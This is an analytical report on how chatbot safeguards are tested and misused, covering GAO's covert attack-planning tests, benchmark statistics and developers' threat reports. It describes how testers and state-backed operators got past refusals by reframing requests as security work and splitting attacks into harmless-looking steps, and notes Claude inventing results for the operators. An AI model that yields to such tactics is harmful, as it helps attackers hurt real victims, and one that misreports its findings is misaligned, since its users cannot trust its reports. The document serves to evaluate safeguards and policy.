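GAO tested the products the public uses, including their filters and account suspensions, which benchmarks often leave out. Unlike the UK's AI Security Institute, which usually works with the developer, GAO tested covertly, so no company could prepare for the test or treat the testers' accounts differently.

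GAO's staff could also respond to a refusal by trying something else, which the single messages in FORTRESS don't allow.

One company's representatives reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that its chatbot had answered a third harmlessly, refused a third and redirected a third towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop. Exact thirds would mean there were no harmful answers, but GAO still got its plan. The company may have been rounding, since three groups of 33% would leave out three of every 300 prompts. Parts of the plan may also have come from answers that looked harmless on their own.

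In either case, a benchmark that graded each response separately could have recorded an attack success rate of about 1%, even though the user ended up with a complete plan. An official who saw only that rate would have thought the product was well protected. The low FORTRESS scores of the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't measure how well those models would resist a user who keeps trying for hours.

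GAO's yes-or-no results have the opposite weakness, because a platform that refused 100 requests before complying gets the same "yes" as one that refused two. The results table also puts refusals, removals and account suspensions in a single row, although they are very different obstacles. A refusal delays an attacker by a minute or so. A suspension forces the attacker to open a new account and may bring them to the attention of the company, which could alert the police. A test that ends when the user has a plan can't measure how often such users would be caught before acting on it.

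Walsh said "those safeguards didn't work", referring to the refusals and redirections, because GAO still got what it was after. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, points out that the written report describes safeguards that triggered and that GAO then circumvented. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on the attacker. The refusals might discourage an angry teenager acting on impulse, but they are little protection against someone willing to spend a day on the task.

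### How little one success shows

GAO's test can't provide a success rate for any platform. If only 5% of users who spent up to 12 hours on a platform would get a complete plan, a single test of that platform would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of producing the result GAO saw.

When all n independent trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from p, where pⁿ = 0.025, to 100%.

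| Trials, all successful | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 88% |

For any single platform, the true success rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The four tests together narrow the range. If they were independent, the average success rate across the four platforms was probably at least 40%, even if the platforms' rates differ, because for any given average, four successes in a row are most likely when all the rates are equal. It is reasonable to conclude that users like GAO's testers could often get round the protections on popular chatbots in spring 2026, but not that they always could or that any particular chatbot was easy to misuse. According to The Stochastic Parrot, GAO acknowledges that its sample wasn't statistically significant.

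The results couldn't be used to rank the platforms either, even if GAO had named them. All four complied, so the main result doesn't separate them. One platform didn't suggest a time for the attack, but it might have in the other scenario or with another tester. "Less than 12 hours" could mean one hour on one platform and eleven on another. Random assignment kept GAO from giving a platform it distrusted the easier scenario, but two platforms per scenario and one test per platform were too few to make the platforms comparable.

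To rank the platforms, GAO could give each one the same scenario several times, with different testers, and record the hours and number of prompts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a platform that complies 90% of the time from one that complies 50% of the time, GAO would need about 20 tests of each. Testing four platforms would therefore take 80 tests, or at most 960 hours of prompting if no test takes longer than the original ones did. The Boston trial took far more time than that, so this would be feasible, although checking 80 plans with experts would add a lot of work.

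An earlier covert test came closer to this design. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence and ran hundreds of tests on the free versions of ten chatbots, which they named. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten gave actionable help. If each chatbot had 30 independent tests, the margin of error on its success rate would be at most about 18 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell the best from the worst. A parent or a school could use that result. GAO's work adds the expert checks and shows how far a determined adult can get.

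### Could a search engine have done the same?

According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO doesn't describe any comparison group that tried to make the same plans with a search engine alone, so "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate. It also covers a very wide range. Finishing in 12 hours is about seven times as fast if the work would otherwise take two 40-hour weeks, and more than 40 times as fast if it would take three months, or about 500 working hours.

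In the Boston trial, novices without AI did about as well on the core tasks as those with it. Without that comparison group, the trial could have led to headlines that AI helped beginners produce a virus.

The estimate could still be roughly right. Chatbots are good at gathering scattered facts into a plan, and in the biology studies, too, the larger benefits were mostly on written work. Speed matters because a plan that takes months gives the planner more time to lose interest and the police more time to notice. To measure the benefit, GAO could give a second team the same scenario and a search engine, then have experts grade both teams' plans without knowing which team wrote which. Until then, officials can use GAO's result as evidence about safeguards, but not to estimate how many more attacks chatbots make possible.

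The testers' skill also matters. They worked for an audit agency and knew, or could look up, the common ways around safeguards. Someone less skilled might have taken longer or given up. An experienced attacker might have been faster but would have had less need for a chatbot.

### The companies' replies

All four developers sent written comments, and each has said that its product has improved since the test.

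Anthropic's objections were the most detailed of those described in news reports. It said that it couldn't verify the findings, and it disputed the comparison between models. It didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and told GAO that "we take the finding seriously". It also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes an attacker can defeat any one of them.

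The objection to comparing models is sound, for the reasons already given. The point about verification is harder to assess. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, and that at least one company discussed hundreds of prompts with GAO. A company would need the complete conversations to determine whether a plan was as useful as GAO thought and which layer of protection had failed. The argument about layers is a weaker defence, because GAO tested the whole product and still got a plan. It would be stronger if Anthropic could show that a later layer, such as a review of suspicious accounts, would have caught a real attacker afterwards.

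Google replied that it continues to improve its models and that GAO had tested earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release (Mascaro quotes all three).

Google's point about age is fair. Seven months passed between the April tests and the report's public release, and several developers replaced their leading models in that time. But developers could give the same answer to any slow evaluation, and newer models aren't necessarily harder to misuse. The companies could support their claims by publishing results from similar tests of their current products.

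GAO accepted that the companies would continue to refine their safeguards but didn't soften its conclusion. Walsh told reporters that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk to the nation. That assessment is consistent with earlier findings. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and in December 2025 GAO described researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards a day after its release. GAO's success was therefore unsurprising. The new finding was that common techniques were enough to get a whole plan that experts considered workable from products anyone can use.

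GAO's evidence doesn't fully support two of its broader claims. GAO concludes that its staff "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. But the test didn't cover obtaining materials, building or operating equipment, or avoiding arrest, all of which the plans would have required. Walsh also said that working out the motive behind a question is currently beyond this technology. Four tests can show only that the systems sometimes failed to do so.

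### The response in Congress

GAO's summary makes no recommendations, leaving the choice of remedy to Congress. Hassan expects to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has said that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. Hassan called the threat "no longer theoretical" and warned that, if Congress doesn't act, somebody will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes real cases that support the claim that the threat is no longer theoretical better than GAO's test does, since nobody in the test meant any harm.

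Republicans have also shown interest in the subject. In March, before GAO ran its tests, the Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a letter asking GAO to review terrorists' use of AI. The letter also covers propaganda, recruitment and AI agents that plan by themselves, but a test of attack planning provides little evidence about those subjects.

Hassan's committee could ask GAO to check the companies' claims of improvement by repeating the test on the current products. One new trial per platform wouldn't be enough. If better safeguards had cut the share of attempts that produce a complete plan from 100% to 50%, a single trial would still have an even chance of producing one, and GAO would see no improvement. The chance of getting a complete plan in all of ten trials would be about 0.1%.

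## Recorded misuse and what benchmarks predict about it

GAO's testers did not intend to carry out the plans they got from the chatbots. A test is most useful to officials if it predicts what people who do intend harm will manage to do, and checking those predictions requires a record of actual misuse. Most of the public record comes from AI developers. Its best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

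### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which broke into "a handful" of its targets.

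Human operators picked the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators mainly approved each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the hacking campaign. That share of the labour doesn't measure uplift, because government hackers broke into organisations like the targets long before they had AI. Claude may have saved the operators a lot of staff time without adding many victims. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

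The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaign had been running.

Several independent security researchers doubted that AI had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the company hadn't published technical indicators, such as internet addresses used in the attack, that other organisations could have used to look for the same intruders. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests but gave no formula. The AI's share would be larger in a count of requests, since it sent several per second, than in a count of important decisions, most of which the humans made. Anthropic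 also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends in the same report that security teams use AI for defence.

### Why a test of single requests would miss it

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the campaign as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A benchmark of openly harmful requests doesn't measure how a model responds to such tasks. FORTRESS would not have helped anyway, because it excludes offensive cyber operations.

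When each step of an attack looks harmless, the over-refusal score may predict a model's behaviour better than the attack success rate does. Claude 4 Opus in its thinking mode refused 1.7% of the harmless prompts in FORTRESS. At that rate, it would refuse three or four steps of a 200-step attack, and the attacker could reword those or do them by hand. A developer that reduces over-refusal to help honest users also makes this kind of misuse easier, unless it monitors each account's overall activity.

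Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes several more cases of this kind. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get round export controls through price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches that "seem individually mundane". Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units' requests for profiles and propaganda, but still helped them build much of their surveillance software. A company in China used Claude to run fake personas on dating apps. Its instructions read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

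A capability evaluation such as the simulated network attack used on Kimi K3 would have been a better warning, because it measures whether a model can link many steps. Predicting when attackers would start using that ability would still have been hard. Anthropic had expected models' cyber capabilities to grow but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale.

Developers could also test their monitoring directly. Testers would run a staged campaign through ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and record how many steps they completed before anyone noticed. An official would learn more about the espionage risk from that number than from another refusal rate.

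### The cases in the 2026 threat reports

Anthropic's September report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical of misuse. Malpedia, a German research institute's inventory of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 groups from the report and omits at least one.

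OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) focuses heavily on fraud and covert political influence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw. The AI was probably not Google's own Gemini. The evidence of AI use was the code's textbook formatting and an invented severity score.

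The developers' evidence on whether AI made a difference varies from case to case.

| Case | What the AI did | Did its help matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage against Ukraine and other countries (Anthropic) | Helped run phishing and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Probably, because each detection cost the attackers less time |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group (Anthropic) | Did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Probably, by making the theft faster |
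| Dating apps with fake personas (Anthropic) | Wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Yes, by replacing a large workforce |
| Influence campaign against Japan's prime minister (OpenAI) | Refused to plan it | Apparently not, since the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Planned mass attack through an unknown software flaw (Google) | Helped find the flaw and write the attack code | Perhaps, but Google may have prevented the attack |
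| Research on bird flu in mammals (Anthropic) | Helped with study design and data analysis | Only a little, in Anthropic's judgement |

The dating apps are the clearest example of uplift. At one message a minute, people would have needed about 39,000 hours to write what Claude wrote, or nearly 500 people working full-time for two weeks. The personas reached at least 25,000 people. But the company still hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make.

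AI seems to have mattered less in influence operations. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, largely because some of the accounts posting them were more popular than others. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in a Russian campaign in Latin America, employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the published research themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise saw no breakthrough in influence operations, and found that attackers most often used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. By November, though, it described a shift from basic prompting to teams of AI agents that work autonomously.

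### 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Its three authors, all Anthropic employees, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each account's actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

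The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and it could in principle explain the whole increase. For example, if there were 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts in each period, and Anthropic caught 10% of both kinds in the first, a third of the banned accounts would be higher-risk. If it caught 25% of the higher-risk accounts and still 10% of the others in the second, the share would rise to 56% with no change in the attackers.

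The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it connected its techniques into an automated operation. This suggests that a benchmark that tests hacking skills one at a time could also miss the most dangerous uses.

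The risk scores can't be used as a measure of actual harm when checking a benchmark's predictions. Anthropic designed them to identify cases that deserve attention, and an account can score highly before anyone has been attacked.

### Two violent attacks

Police investigations provide some evidence of misuse that doesn't depend on developers detecting it. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, slightly injuring seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings. He had served in the special forces, so the answers may have done little more than save him some searching.

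In May 2025, a bomber killed himself and injured four people at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to the federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The application may have helped with the instructions, but the complaint also accused the defendant of shipping him large amounts of an explosive ingredient, which a chatbot couldn't have supplied.

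Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without AI. To judge that, investigators would need the full conversations and an expert opinion on what each attacker already knew and what they could easily have found elsewhere.

### What the record leaves out

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Attackers also use legitimate customers' accounts. One member of the extortion group used a victim's stolen access key to run attacks through Claude for about three weeks. OpenAI often has to estimate scammers' earnings from what they typed into ChatGPT, and it cautions that it can't verify those claims. Outsiders, in turn, have to rely on what developers report. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims in September "cannot be verified".

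Outsiders can check some of the September report's claims because, unlike the 2025 disclosure, it includes technical indicators for many of its cases. Microsoft had also described the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi two months before the report.

Misuse of open-weight models is mostly invisible, because no developer sees the requests. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch off the system. In another case, a service for life-science researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's count of misuse could therefore fall while total misuse stayed the same.

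The reports also don't measure incidents against a common base, such as the number of users. A hypothetical Model A could have four times as many published incidents as Model B but far fewer per user, if it had many more users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Published incidents per million users | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share of incidents the developer detects and publishes | 80% | 20% |
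| Actual incidents per million users | 0.5 | 10 |

B's rate is five times A's after adjusting for the number of users, and 20 times A's after also adjusting for detection. Developers don't publish their detection rates and probably don't know them. Staged campaigns would let developers estimate these rates.

Catastrophic attacks are too rare to study in this way. If none occurs in four years, the true rate could still be as high as three every four years, at 95% confidence. The models also changed so much during that time that the early years are of little use for estimating the present rate. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Such predictions can help officials look for warning signs, but one event would be weak evidence that the prediction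 method works in general.

### Could anyone test whether benchmarks predict misuse?

A misuse benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast actual misuse. The basic test is whether models with worse scores at release later have more incidents per user. None of the developers' threat reports compares incident rates with benchmark scores across models, and developers haven't published the data outsiders would need to make the comparison.

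A study of whether benchmarks predict misuse would need the number of incidents for each model version and period, with shared definitions of an incident and its severity. It would also need the number of users and requests, an estimate of the share of incidents detected, and benchmark scores for the same version with the same safeguards. Incidents per request is probably the better measure for automated attacks, since one user can send thousands of requests. But an agent may need many requests for a task that a chatbot user completes in one, so the study should also report incidents per user.

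Even with these data, the result would be uncertain. If a study of 20 models found a correlation of 0.5 between scores and incident rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. The models would also come from only a few companies, so the study would have fewer than 20 independent comparisons.

Capability scores can also mislead because developers add safeguards to the models that score highest. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The bird flu researcher could use only its weakest models because Anthropic had blocked that kind of work on the others. A simple comparison could therefore suggest that more capable models are safer, when the cause is better protection. The absence of cases on Fable is also weak evidence by itself, since the public had access to it for only about two months of the period covered.

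Developers could do a smaller study now with the requests they already have from banned accounts. They could remove identifying details, turn the requests into test cases and give them to several models under the same conditions. If a model with a low FORTRESS score still helped with most of these cases, officials would know that the score was a poor guide to this kind of misuse. This study wouldn't measure harm, but it would use requests from real attackers.

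### What incident-reporting rules collect

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report serious incidents involving a model to the AI Office, including deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It should identify the model, the victims and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them. Developers also have to look for related near misses, which are more common than disasters and so more useful for statistics.

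California will collect much less information about misuse under SB 53. The law's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and certain cases of loss of control or deception by a model. The 2025 espionage campaign probably wouldn't have qualified, since nobody is known to have died and nobody has estimated the damage at more than $1 billion. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined.

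Neither set of rules requires developers to report the number of users or requests with each incident. The AI Office could ask for those figures and publish rates by model. Until it does, the reports may help officials investigate individual incidents but won't show whether one model is misused more often than another.

### Two readings of the record

Few known cases of misuse come close to the disasters the tests are meant to warn about, and officials can interpret this in two ways.

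One interpretation is that the tests exaggerate the risk. Attackers still need materials, access and money, and the models make mistakes that mislead their users. The Boston laboratory trial of novices in biology and the limited effect of AI on influence operations both support this interpretation. If it is right, governments could restrict fewer models and spend more on ordinary policing and defence.

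Alternatively, safeguards may be preventing harm, or much of it may be going undetected. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts in its report. He argues that investment in safeguards and detection keeps the risks manageable. But such reports include only cases the developer detected, so readers can't tell from them how many it missed. After Anthropic banned the service for life-science researchers, its operator returned within days.

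The first reading is hard to defend for cybercrime and fraud, where attackers have already used AI to steal data from many organisations and deceive thousands of people. For biological weapons, the recorded cases aren't enough to tell whether it is right. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

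The two readings imply different predictions about open-weight models. If safeguards keep serious misuse rare, it should become more common as criminals get capable models whose safeguards they can remove, whereas it should stay rare if the tests exaggerate the risk. Developers' threat reports can't show which is happening, but police and the companies that investigate hacks could record, whenever they can tell, which model an attacker used and what it contributed.
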